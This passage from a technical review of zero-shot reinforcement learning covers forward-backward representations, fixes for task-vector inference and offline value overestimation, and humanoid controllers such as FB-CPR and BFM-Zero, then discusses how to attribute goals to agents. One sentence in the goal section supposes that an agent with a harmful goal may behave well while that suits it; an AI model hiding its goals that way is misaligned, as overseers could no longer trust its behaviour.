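The first term mainly raises the lowest fitted rewards in G, and the second lowers the highest ones in N. The third keeps the fitted rewards close to those from regression. In the example with unevenly sampled data, G contains only x = 1, and the first two terms fall as z rises. If λ is small enough, z becomes positive and the agent goes right. But no multiple of x is higher at x = 0 than at both of its neighbours, so BLS can't make up for a missing feature.

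The optimization takes 500 steps, or about a second, and leaves the agent's networks unchanged. Tu and colleagues tested it on nine groups of navigation and manipulation tasks from the benchmark OGBench, where the agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Features | Regression, sensors | BLS, sensors | Regression, images | BLS, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
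| Laplacian | 13.0 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 30.3 |
| ICVF | 25.8 | 28.3 | 23.2 | 23.3 |
| Hilbert | 31.1 | 39.1 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| FB | 40.8 | 44.8 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6 | 45.3 | 35.7 | 39.8 |

With Hilbert features and sensor input, BLS did about as well as an agent trained specifically to reach goals, which scored 37.7%.

Another experiment varied the number of Hilbert features in one maze while keeping the number of labelled states fixed. Going from 50 features to 500 reduced success from 74% to 9% with regression, but only from 88% to 80% with BLS. Since both methods used the same pretrained policies, most of the drop under regression came from the choice of task vector, which can make a larger representation seem worse than it is.

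The gains were smaller on tasks with rewards at every step. Over 20 simulated movement and navigation tasks, the average return rose from 563 to 619. On 45 humanoid tasks, the score relative to an expert rose from 0.50 to 0.65, but a simple older method, which gives high-reward states more weight in the average, reached 0.61. Starting BLS from that method's vector raised the score to 0.70. On the 50 target poses, starting BLS from B(g) raised success from 50.0% to 51.6%, which is within the variation between runs.

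BLS also needs a suitable λ. Small values worked better for sparse rewards and large values for dense ones. In the OGBench tests, λ ranged from 0.3 to 20 depending on the features and the type of input, so a user with an unfamiliar task would have to guess the value.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) presents a different correction. It uses F and B to estimate how often a policy would visit each stored state, and weights the states accordingly. In the comparison by Tu and colleagues, it averaged 40.2% on OGBench with FB, about the same as regression. Results differed widely between tasks, however. Success at arranging a scene rose from 8% to 34%, while success in several mazes fell.

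### Discovering the reward by acting

So far the user has described the task in advance. If the reward comes from a person's reactions or from electricity prices, the agent may have to visit states to learn it. It already has a family of policies that can take it to informative states, so it doesn't have to explore at random before running the regression.

Rupf and colleagues had their agent keep a running estimate ẑ from the rewards seen so far, together with a matrix that records which features it has observed:

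V = λI + φ(s₁)φ(s₁)ᵀ + φ(s₂)φ(s₂)ᵀ + …

Here λ is a small constant that makes V invertible. At each step, the agent follows the policy with the highest value of

ψ(s, z)·ẑ + β √(ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z))

The first part is the return the agent expects from the policy, and the second is a bonus for features whose rewards the agent is still unsure about. If each feature marks one room, V essentially counts the visits to each room. After 100 visits to the first room and one to the second, the bonus for an expected visit to the second room is about ten times larger than for the first. The bonus shrinks as the agent gathers data.

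The method comes from the theory of linear bandits, where an agent repeatedly picks an option whose average reward is a weighted sum of known numbers with unknown weights. If the successor features and policies are exact and the reward is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, the total loss after n episodes grows roughly like d√n, so the average loss per episode goes to zero. The proof covers a version that picks a new policy only at the start of each episode, but a version that updates at every step learned faster in practice.

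On 12 tasks with three simulated bodies, the agent matched regression on 50,000 labelled states within five episodes, or 5,000 steps. Regression may need fewer labels than that, since 50,000 is just the customary number. A fairer test fitted z by regression to the same number of states from each source. The states the agent chose itself gave better policies than states from randomly chosen task vectors, and tended to give better policies than states from a general exploration algorithm.

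The agent can also adapt to a changing reward. In one test, the target speed of a walking robot began to change after an initial period. The agent adapted poorly when it weighted all observations equally, and much better when it gradually reduced the weight of old ones. If it reduced their weight too quickly, it stayed uncertain and could settle on poor behaviour.

Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, derive almost the same rule and test it in a 9 × 9 grid with nine features. The agent behaved optimally after about 100 to 150 noisy rewards, whereas labelling every state once would take 81 labels. When the features marked regions of the grid, the agent visited each region but ignored the far corners, because visiting another square in the same region could not change its estimate.

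All rewards in that experiment were weighted sums of the features plus noise, so the test did not involve projection error. Exploration can't remove projection error. In the three-state example with a reward at x = 0, an agent that visits all states equally often becomes more and more certain that z = 0.

### Searching over task vectors

An agent can also try out task vectors and keep those that earn the most actual reward. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) starts from the regression solution and gives two ways to improve it.

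The first, ReLA, splits the value of a policy into two parts:

Q_r = ψ·z₀ + Q_{r − φ·z₀}

The agent can already compute the value of the part of the reward that regression captured. It trains a small network to predict the value of the rest, then adjusts z to increase the total. The second method, LoLA, samples several vectors near the current one, runs the policy for each from the same state for a fixed number of steps, and moves towards the vectors that earned more reward. Starting repeatedly from the same state is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a physical robot.

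On 19 simulated movement and navigation tasks, the two methods improved on regression by 10% to 30%, and LoLA gained about 10% within the first 20 episodes. The gains were larger on a humanoid. LoLA improved almost steadily. ReLA sometimes got worse at first, and retraining the whole policy network caused a much larger initial drop. The pretrained agents therefore already contained better policies that regression had failed to select.

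Besides projection error, some policies must also have been imperfect. When Sikchi and colleagues searched for the vector that did best on the fitted reward, they still found improvements of 10% to 15% over the regression solution for two of the feature types. With exact training, that solution would already have been optimal for the fitted reward. Searching with the true reward gave even better results.

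Search did not help in the OGBench tests by Tu and colleagues. After 20 episodes per task, ReLA averaged 20.8% and LoLA 27.7%, compared with 28.7% for plain regression and 35.1% for BLS. In these tests the agent gets a reward only when it reaches the goal, so many of the 20 episodes may have given it no reward to learn from.

### Adding meta-learning

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one from its own experience. The agent can adapt within a few episodes, but often fails on rewards unlike those in training. Zero-shot agents handle new rewards in a familiar environment, but fail if training mixes several environments, because they can't identify which one they are in.

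*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* combines the two approaches in a system called MetaBFM. A memory network estimates the current dynamics from recent steps and passes the estimate to the policy. The policy also receives two settings, α and β, which the user can change after training. With α = 0, the policy acts as a zero-shot agent and follows a task vector that it infers from the rewards seen so far. With α = 1 and β = 0, it explores. With both set to 1, it follows the observed rewards as a meta-learning agent would.

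In one test, agents had to reach a goal despite wind from an unknown direction, and none of the training goals were in the upper-left quarter of the map. In reward-following mode, MetaBFM nearly matched ordinary meta-learning on the kinds of goals it had trained on. For goals in the upper-left quarter, zero-shot mode did much better. It kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although training had covered only three at a time.

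A two-legged walker showed the same pattern. It trained on 10,000 variants of its body and was rewarded only for walking forward. In zero-shot mode it learned to walk backward, crouch and walk while crouching, which the ordinary meta-learning agent failed to do. But zero-shot mode was noticeably worse at the original walking task, so the user has to know which mode suits the task.

MetaBFM also matched ordinary meta-learning on 45 robot-arm tasks from its training set, but it failed on five new manipulation tasks in both modes. It did better when the new task was only to reach a hidden target. Zero-shot mode kept improving over many episodes, while the other modes succeeded about as often as chance. The targets were states that the arm had visited while exploring, so reaching them required no new skill.

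## Training data, exploration and use on robots

Like MetaBFM, every zero-shot agent depends on its training data. The data needs no rewards, but it has to cover the states relevant to later tasks. A state missing from the data does not enter the average that produces the task vector, so a reward placed there has no effect. The data must also include the outcomes of different actions. If some actions are missing, the agent can badly overestimate their value.

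### Why unseen actions look good

FB's training target uses the action a′ that π_z takes in the next state, which is the action with the highest F·z. If the data contains no example of that action, F's prediction for it is extrapolated, and taking the maximum favours predictions that are too high. An agent that can act in its environment would try the action and discover the error, but with a fixed dataset the error goes uncorrected and training passes the inflated value back to earlier states.

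The error can also compound. Suppose the network rates some unseen action 10% higher than the recorded one in every state. With γ = 0.98, each update multiplies the next state's value for the recorded action by 0.98 × 1.1 ≈ 1.08, so the estimates grow without limit if the states form a loop.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* tested FB in a maze. As the dataset became smaller or less varied, FB's predicted values rose, even though the resulting policies earned little reward. In another test, the researchers removed every transition with a leftward push from the data. FB then reached neither test goal, although the remaining data was enough to learn routes to both. Agents trained on a single task also overestimate values when learning from fixed datasets, but FB does so for a whole family of tasks.

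### Conservative FB

The paper's remedy adapts conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard method for learning one task from a fixed dataset. It adds a penalty to the FB loss, which is roughly

α × ( E[F(s, â, z)·z] − E[F(s, a, z)·z] )

Here a is the recorded action and â is an action that the agent currently values highly. The penalty lowers the values of actions like â and raises those of recorded ones. If the recorded action already has the highest value, the two effects largely cancel. Results were fragile when α was fixed, so the method adjusts it during training.

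This version is called value-conservative FB. A second version, measure-conservative FB, replaces the last z in each product with B(x) for states x from the data. This lowers the predicted visits to all states after an unseen action, which lowers the action's estimated value only if rewards are never negative, as the paper assumes. If there were a penalty at x, predicting fewer visits to x would raise the estimated value instead.

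The main tests used 17 tasks from ExORL, a benchmark whose datasets come from exploration algorithms, with only 100,000 transitions per dataset. The average score was 148 for value-conservative FB, 136 for measure-conservative FB and 99 for ordinary FB. Value-conservative FB scored 20% higher than CQL, although CQL trained on each task's reward. Almost every method did badly on data from random actions, since a penalty can't supply missing information. With the full datasets, the scores were 267, 271 and 256, in the same order, so conservatism does little harm when there is plenty of data.

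Data from agents pursuing a single task was harder to learn from. On two simulated runners, ordinary FB reached 10% of CQL's score, and value-conservative FB reached about two thirds.

### BREEZE

*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) reports that these penalties only partly fix the predictions. F·B approximates a density of visits, which can't be negative, but on two walker tasks FB predicted many negative values and some enormous ones. Measure-conservative FB reduced both errors without removing them.

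The BREEZE method learns a separate function V(s, z) for the best value among the recorded actions in a state. It uses a lopsided regression that weights errors by 0.99 when V is too low and by 0.01 when V is too high. If a state has two equally common recorded actions worth 0 and 10, ordinary regression gives 5, while this one gives 9.9. V then replaces the value of the policy's own action in the extra Q-learning loss for F, so an unseen action can't inflate that target.

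The policy learns by imitating recorded actions, with more weight on those that have a high F·z. In the default setting, an advantage of 20 makes an action count about 2.7 times as much. The policy is a diffusion model, which can represent several very different good actions in the same state. At test time, the agent samples a few actions from it and takes the one with the highest F·z. BREEZE also uses attention networks for F and B.

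With 100,000 transitions per dataset, BREEZE scored highest in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and body. Its average was 311, against 211 for value-conservative FB and 193 for ordinary FB. The conservative penalty improved the average by only 9%, compared with about 50% in the original paper. The two studies used different datasets, and Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each training run, which hides any later decline. Picking that checkpoint also requires testing on the tasks, which a user can't do if the future task is unknown.

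The diffusion policy accounts for much of the gain on some bodies. Replacing it with a simpler policy reduced the score from 725 to 530 on one quadruped dataset, but raised it slightly, from 693 to 707, on the corresponding walker dataset. The diffusion policy also takes longer to choose an action.

### Hidden state and changed dynamics

These methods assume that the agent sees the full state. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, describes two ways in which FB fails when the agent does not. The agent misidentifies the task when B receives noisy observations, and misidentifies its current state when F and the policy receive them. Jeen gives the networks a memory that compresses recent observations and actions.

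A change in dynamics is also a kind of hidden state. A robot can't observe its mass, but it can infer it from how its body responded to recent actions. This inference is easier within the range of the training data. Jeen trained agents on bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, so they have to interpolate on a normal body and extrapolate on one with twice the usual values.

### Gathering data when none exists

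An agent without a dataset can collect one by following its own policies while it trains. The simplest approach is to select those policies with random task vectors. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* tested this on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints. The data stopped becoming more varied, and the robot dragged its feet. Adding a second critic that rewarded a better gait reduced the dragging, but the robot then explored even less. The researchers suspect that this critic rewarded standing still.

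Their method, FB-MEBE, sends the robot towards states it has rarely visited. A density model estimates how common each stored state is, and the agent picks a stored state s as its next goal with a probability proportional to

density(s)^(−β)

It then follows the policy for z = B(s). With β = 2, a stored state from a region with a tenth of the density of another is 100 times as likely to be picked. Because the sparser region has fewer stored states, it gets only about ten times as many goals in total as a denser region of the same size. Four fifths of the task vectors come from this rule and the rest are random.

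FB-MEBE had the highest average return over 17 tasks in which the robot had to walk at a particular velocity, and its gains were clearest at high speeds. On body-tilting tasks, FB-MEBE did better at large angles and worse at small ones. Picking stored goals without favouring rare ones gave about the same average performance and faster learning, so the benefit of favouring rare goals depends on the tasks.

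The exploration was also not fully general, because the researchers steered the agent toward the kind of variety that would matter in the later tasks. For the velocity tasks, they measured rarity only by horizontal velocity and discarded states in which the robot tilted by more than 21.5 degrees, because a falling robot can reach high speeds. For the tilting tasks, they measured rarity by the direction of gravity relative to the body. The density model would also be less accurate if it had to cover the whole state.

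The policies worked on a physical Go2 without further training. An operator used a joystick to set speed, tilt and height, and the robot could, for example, walk forward with its body pitched by 15 degrees.

Agents with world models can explore in a similar way. Jeen's PEARL, which manages the energy use of buildings, first seeks states where its learned models are most uncertain. It then plans by comparing the predicted rewards of many action sequences.

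### Learning from human motion

Exploration is harder with a humanoid than with a quadruped because most movements make the humanoid fall. But people have recorded large amounts of human motion, and *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) uses such recordings to guide FB. The method is called forward-backward representations with conditional policy regularization (FB-CPR).

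The recordings contain 8,902 motions totalling about 29 hours, including walking, dancing and household activities. They show body positions but not the forces that produced them, so the agent can't copy actions directly. It also collects 30 million steps of its own experience in a simulator. The simulated body has 69 action dimensions and a state of 358 numbers.

FB-CPR first assigns a task vector to each recording by averaging B over its states, the same formula that FB uses for demonstrations. A discriminator network then looks at a state s and a task vector z. It estimates the probability D(s, z) that s comes from a recording with that vector rather than from the policy π_z. The policy receives the reward

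log( D(s, z) / (1 − D(s, z)) )

This reward is 0 when the discriminator can't tell the two apart and about 1.39 when it is 80% sure that the state is from a recording. A critic Q_D learns the expected discounted sum of these rewards, and the policy maximizes

F(s, a, z)·z + α Q_D(s, a, z)

The first term encourages success at the task, and the second encourages human-like movement. During training, z comes from recordings, from states the agent has visited and from random directions. The vectors from recordings give the agent practice at particular human movements, while the others keep it from learning only to imitate.

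The discriminator needs z as an input because otherwise the policies would only have to match the recordings as a whole. Together they could visit all the right body positions without any one policy reproducing a single recorded motion. When Tirinzoni and colleagues removed z from the discriminator, the agent became worse at following recordings, though it earned about as much on reward tasks. Removing F·z from the policy's objective made the agent worse at both.

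The tests covered 45 reward functions, 50 target poses and 990 unseen recordings. FB-CPR's average return on the reward tasks was 152, against 250 for TD3 trained separately on each task and 106 for ASE, an earlier zero-shot method that also learns from recordings. FB-CPR reached 48% of the poses, while TD3 reached 98%. It followed 83% of the unseen recordings from start to finish within a set distance. A larger network with 288 million parameters raised the return to 180 and success on poses to 66%. On the unseen recordings, a measure of tracking error that does not require exact timing fell from 1.39 to 1.13, but the share followed from start to finish rose only from 83% to 84%.

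Fifty people also compared videos of FB-CPR and TD3. On the reward tasks, they judged both to succeed about equally often and found FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases. A reward for moving forward does not specify how to move, but FB-CPR can learn this from the recordings used in training.

Movements on the ground remained difficult. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* reports FB-CPR scores from 15 to 192 on eight crawling tasks, with four below 23. Ordinary FB scored between 1 and 43 on the same tasks. Tirinzoni and colleagues also report unnatural movements when the humanoid falls or stands. The agent senses only its own body, so it can't navigate around obstacles or handle objects.

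### Comparison with planning

Tirinzoni and colleagues compared FB-CPR with agents that plan. Two planners with learned models performed poorly on every kind of task. A third, Diffuser, which generates whole trajectories with a diffusion model, had an average return of 85 on the reward tasks. FB-CPR averaged 152, and a planner that could use the simulator itself as a perfect model averaged 179. For an episode of 300 steps, which is ten simulated seconds, the planner with the simulator needed at least 30 minutes and Diffuser needed about five hours. FB-CPR took 12 seconds, including the time to infer the task vector.

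The planners may have done worse partly because they learned offline, so this comparison is weaker evidence about learned world models than it appears. Their fixed dataset combined FB-CPR's stored experience with simulated imitations of the recordings, whereas FB-CPR collected its own experience and could correct its mistakes as it trained. A version of FB trained offline on all 30 million of FB-CPR's transitions also did much worse than FB-CPR.

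In the tests of distributional successor features, where all methods had the same data, world models did best at hopping but not in the mazes or the kitchen. The approach that makes better use of the data seems to depend on the task, but zero-shot agents are clearly faster after training.

### BFM-Zero on a physical humanoid

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) extended FB-CPR to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They used 40 recordings of human motion, about 2.4 hours in total, which they adapted to the robot's proportions. All training took place in simulation.

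A physical robot provides less information than a simulated one. The G1's sensors measure joint positions and speeds, the body's rotation speed and the direction of gravity, but not the body's height or linear speed. The policy receives only these measurements and the observations and actions from the previous four steps. During training, F, B and the critics can also receive the full simulated state, because the robot doesn't need the critics to act. This extra information can improve the policy by making the value estimates used to train it more accurate.

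To prepare the policy for differences between the simulator and the real robot, the researchers changed the masses of the simulated robot's body parts by up to 5%, shifted its centre of mass by up to 2 centimetres, varied the friction, added sensor noise and pushed it at random. The short history lets the policy adjust to conditions it can't observe directly.

The policy maximizes the sum of three terms:

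F·z + λ_D Q_D + λ_R Q_R

F·z and Q_D serve the same purposes as in FB-CPR. The new critic Q_R predicts future penalties for unsafe or impractical behaviour, such as the robot pushing its joints to their limits, changing actions abruptly, hitting its own body or letting its feet slip. These penalties don't depend on the requested task. Even with exact networks, π_z would no longer be guaranteed to maximize the requested reward, because it also has to look human and avoid penalties. F still predicts where the resulting policy goes.

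Removing the penalties made little difference in simulation and sometimes improved the scores, but it made the policy highly unstable on the physical robot. The robot used large motor commands that the simulator did not model accurately, and it placed its feet less precisely.

The next table compares the deployable policy with a privileged version that receives the full state and trains with fixed physics. The reward score is an average over 24 tasks, with a maximum of 500. The errors measure the distance from the desired joint angles, so lower is better.

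| Version | Test simulator | Reward score | Tracking error | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Isaac, fixed physics | 299.3 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Deployable | Isaac, randomized physics | 221.9 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Deployable | MuJoCo, randomized physics | 207.3 | 1.08 | 1.10 |

The deployable version earned 26% less reward than the privileged one, but its tracking error was only 2.5% higher. The two versions differ in both information and physics, so the table can't separate the two effects. Moving to MuJoCo, a simulator the policy had not trained in, reduced the reward by another 7%.

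Part of the loss on reward tasks may come from the task vector. Li and colleagues inferred it from a random sample of stored states, and different samples gave different policies. A few of these policies did very badly at standing still. States from the human recordings gave better task vectors for ordinary walking, while states from the agent's own experience gave better ones for crouching and turning on the spot.

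In a separate test, increasing z from 32 to 512 dimensions raised the reward score from 214 to 307, but with 1,024 dimensions the score fell to 252. Searching over task vectors recovered the lost performance on the tasks the researchers tried. As in the experiments with Hilbert features, the larger representation contained good policies that the usual averaging formula did not select.

### What the robot could do

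The researchers ran a single trained policy on the physical G1. The robot followed recordings of dancing, fighting and sports, and moved smoothly between a series of target poses. With simple reward functions, it walked in a requested direction, sat down, crouched and raised its arms. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with raised arms. It recovered from kicks and hard pushes. After someone pulled it to the ground, it stood up and returned to its target pose, although its task vector described only the pose.

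On the physical robot, Li and colleagues measured only tracking. For reward tasks and target poses, they show demonstrations but report no success rates. The average tracking error over six motions was 1.14, compared with 0.80 in the randomized simulator. They describe the gap as about 0.012 radians (0.7 degrees) per joint, apparently by dividing by the number of joints. But the error is the length of a vector with 29 entries, so the typical error per joint is the total divided by √29. That is about 12 degrees on the robot and 8.6 degrees in simulation, a gap of more than 3 degrees.

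When the first task vector is not good enough, the agent can search for a better one in simulation. In one test, the researchers fixed a 4-kilogram weight to the robot's torso and had it stand on one leg. With z = B(g), the robot lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. They used the cross-entropy method, which tries many vectors, keeps the best and samples new ones around them. With the resulting vector, the physical robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. For a leap on a surface with different friction, they searched over a sequence of task vectors and reduced the tracking error by about 29%. The networks stayed the same in both cases.

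These searches need a simulator that reflects the new conditions. The range of behaviour is also still limited by the recordings, and Li and colleagues expect more complex movements to need better adaptation while the robot is operating.

### Handling objects

BFM-Zero controls only the robot's body. *I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a box's position, speed and distance from the goal to the state, along with whether each hand is touching the box. F and B then predict what happens to both the robot and the box, and a reward can refer to either. The agent trained on recordings of people handling boxes and of ordinary movement.

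The user specifies a separate reward for each phase of a job. For carrying a box, the phases include approaching, lifting, transporting and lowering it. The system computes a task vector for each phase and switches between these vectors according to distance, contact and progress. A new kind of job therefore requires the user to design both the rewards and the rules for switching.

I-BFM also changes how the policy learns from recordings. BFM-Zero averages B over several future states, which can make movements that begin differently hard to tell apart. I-BFM adds training on two separate targets, the next state and the state eight steps ahead. Without this change, the success rate fell from 94% to 51%.

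The table gives success rates in simulation, where success required the box to end within 20 centimetres of its target. The OmniContact system plans reference movements and then follows them.

| Task | Condition | I-BFM | OmniContact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | Undisturbed | 94% | 93% |
| Carrying | Box knocked away | 91% | 60% |
| Carrying | Robot knocked over | 89% | 1% |
| Pushing | Undisturbed | 75% | 42% |
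| Pushing | Box knocked away | 46% | 40% |
| Pushing | Robot knocked over | 74% | 3% |
| Kicking | Undisturbed | 70% | 1% |
| Kicking | Box knocked away | 57% | 0% |
| Kicking | Robot knocked over | 60% | 0% |

OmniContact and I-BFM carry objects about equally well when undisturbed, and differ mainly in how they recover. After a fall, OmniContact's planned movement no longer fits the robot's position. I-BFM chooses each action from the current state, so it can get up and continue.

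Pushing and kicking still fail often. I-BFM misses the target in a quarter of undisturbed pushes and in more than half when something knocks the box away. Its failed pushes also end farther from the target than OmniContact's. The average final distances, 31 centimetres for I-BFM and 24 for OmniContact, imply that failed pushes end on average at least 64 centimetres from the target for I-BFM and at most about 41 for OmniContact.

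Han and colleagues also showed a physical G1 carrying, pushing and kicking a box, and returning to it after someone had moved it. They report no success rates. The box was a 35-centimetre cube weighing 0.7 kilograms, and the robot worked in a room with a motion-capture system. The tests therefore don't show how well the method works with heavier or irregular objects, or when the robot has to find the object with its own cameras.

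## What goals a zero-shot agent has

One trained network made the G1 humanoid walk, sit down or return to a pose after a fall, depending only on the task vector. While the robot walks forward, its goal seems to be to walk forward. It is less clear whether the network has a goal before anyone supplies a vector. Three accounts of what it means to have a goal differ on this.

### Goals that predict behaviour

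The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this idea by measuring how much better an observer predicts a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a certain goal, with some level of competence, than by guessing at random.

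In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese on the left or the right, and runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer who guesses at random gives each direction a probability of 0.5, so the average log-probability of the mouse's choice is −0.69. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese but makes mistakes can give the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8, which raises the average to −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that runs at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the measure ignores the sign of the goal.

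Now suppose the mouse has a task vector z that specifies a side, and the mouse always runs to that side. If z is fixed at "left", the goal of being on the left predicts every move and the score is 0.69. If z varies at random and the goal may depend only on where the mouse ends up, the score is 0, because the mouse goes left as often as right. The score is 0.69 again if the goal may also depend on z, as in "be on the side that z specifies". MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about goal-conditioned agents in general.

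On this account, a network that hasn't been given a task has the single goal of maximizing φ(s)·z for whatever z it receives. From this goal, we can predict almost nothing about the network's behavior until someone fixes z.

The goal that best predicts an agent's behavior can also be narrower than the one it was given. In one grid experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four. The optimal policy's score for the full region fell, because many policies do well on an easy goal. But the policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so it still scored highly for a goal that included only those. The FB agent given the sum of two goal vectors behaved similarly, going to the nearer goal.

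### Goals from training and goals inside the network

An agent can pursue a goal badly. A weak chess program is presumably trying to win, even though we would predict its moves poorly if we assumed it played optimally. The essay *Focus* therefore drops the competence requirement. It defines a reward of 1 in the goal states and 0 elsewhere, and considers all the policies that reinforcement learning could produce from this reward, including half-trained ones. The closer a system's policy is to one of these, the more focused the system is on the goal.

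The difficulty is deciding which training runs to allow. If training can start from any policy and last for zero steps, every policy counts as perfectly focused on every goal. *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* splits focus into two quantities that are easier to define: how often the system reaches the goal across different environments and starting states, and how many steps it takes compared with the optimum.

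Once z is fixed, a zero-shot agent satisfies the training account almost by construction, because training pushed π_z towards high values of φ·z. This holds even if π_z performs terribly. The account doesn't apply to the network before z is fixed, because the network is not yet a policy that one could compare with others.

On the third account, a system has a goal if it represents one internally. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give two reasons to examine an agent's internals. An agent that fails may lack the ability rather than the goal, and an agent with a harmful goal may behave well while this is useful to it. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes and trained probes, small networks that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough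 map with the positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the planned moves. The model's actions mostly fitted these maps.

Behaviour alone was harder to interpret. When a maze contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The model may have treated the key as a goal or wrongly assumed that it needed the key.

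A zero-shot agent takes its goal as an input, the vector z, so nobody has to search for it. The entries of z mean little by themselves, but a user can compute φ(s)·z for the stored states and look at the highest-scoring ones.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such method can determine what a system's goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits the system and is not an objective measure.

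Task vectors make this objection exact. In the example with states −1, 0 and 1, a reward of 1 at x = 1 gave a vector in the same direction as a reward of 1 at x = 0 combined with 0.1 at x = 1. The two requests are very different, but nothing in the network distinguishes them, so it is pointless to ask which one is "really" the agent's goal. We do know that training optimized the policy for φ·z, whereas no one can say anything that definite about the mouse.

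### Why the separation is partial

In these agents, the division between knowledge in the network and the goal in the vector is only approximate.

The stored predictions are about particular policies, so they depend on the goals the network trained for. Suppose a network had trained on the fruit map only to find berries. Its prediction for moving from S to P would contain no apples, because the berry policy turns back at P. The apple one step further on appears only in the entry for moving from P to A. A world model would contain both steps, and a planner could combine them.

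F(s, a, z)·B(x) estimates how often π_z will visit x, so a user can check a vector against a list of dangerous states before running it. The estimate assumes that the agent will keep following π_z, so it does not hold if an operator interrupts the agent or changes the vector. The check is also not independent, because the agent uses the same F to choose its actions. An error in F that makes a bad action look good can also make the forecast look safe.

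Competence also varies with the goal. FB-CPR scored far lower on some crawling tasks than on others, even with the same network. An agent that walks well might therefore behave almost randomly when asked to crawl, and good results on one set of vectors are weak evidence about another. MacDermott and colleagues similarly warn that their scores apply only to the situations in which the observer measured them. But an observer who sees a zero-shot agent fail can at least check whether z was right, and so distinguish a lack of skill from a wrong goal.

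The goal encoded in z may also differ from the one the user requested, because regression keeps only the projection of the reward onto the features. When they differ, the fitted reward φ·z predicts the agent's behavior better than the requested reward does.

Some objectives are not in the task vector z. BFM-Zero's policy maximizes task value and human-like movement while minimizing penalties for unsafe behaviour, and those penalties apply whatever the task. Suppose one action has a task value of 10 and a penalty of 4, while another has a task value of 7 and no penalty. The robot should take the second action, though an observer who looked only at z would predict the first. The user also can't override the penalty by scaling up z if the policy network has trained only on vectors of a fixed length.

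Before BFM-Zero receives a task vector, it has no preference between walking and sitting, but training has already made it avoid moving abruptly or letting its feet slip. Changing these tendencies requires more training.

### A world model recovered from choices

An agent that can achieve many different goals must learn more than the berry network, which learned little beyond what its own goal required. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the goals are varied enough, the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities.

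The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and dynamics that do not change, where some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and has a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals. For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability, where δ is the failure rate.

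The proof gives a procedure for estimating the probability p that taking action a in state s leads to s′:

1. Give the agent a goal with two options. It must take action a in state s a total of n times and either reach s′ at most k times or reach it more than k times.
2. Have the agent commit to one option with its first action, and record that action. It never has to carry out the rest.
3. Start with a small k and raise it until the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k".
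4. Estimate p as k/n, using the value of k at the switch.

Suppose p is 0.27 and n is 10. The chance of more than two successes is 53%, so a perfect agent chooses "more than 2". The chance of at most three is 73%, so it chooses "at most 3". The agent switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.3 for p.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but not by an unlimited amount. The error is at most

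√( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.27 and 100 attempts, this is 0.044 for a perfect agent, 0.063 for one that succeeds half as often, and 0.14 for one that succeeds a tenth as often. So even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. Rare transitions are an exception, because a small absolute error can still be many times larger than p.

Agents that pursue only the immediate next state don't need a model, because they only need to know which action is best, not how likely it is to work. If all actions have the same effects, any choice is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so the agent's choices contain no information about them. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract a useful bound on these probabilities from such an agent.

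They tested a simplified procedure in random environments with 20 states and five actions. At a goal depth of 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The agents already planned with a learned world model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but not whether agents without an explicit model acquire one. The theorem also does not imply that an agent uses the model to plan.

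### Weaker assumptions

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The limit is there because an agent that flips a coin between the two options picks the right option half the time. It therefore succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices contain no information about p.

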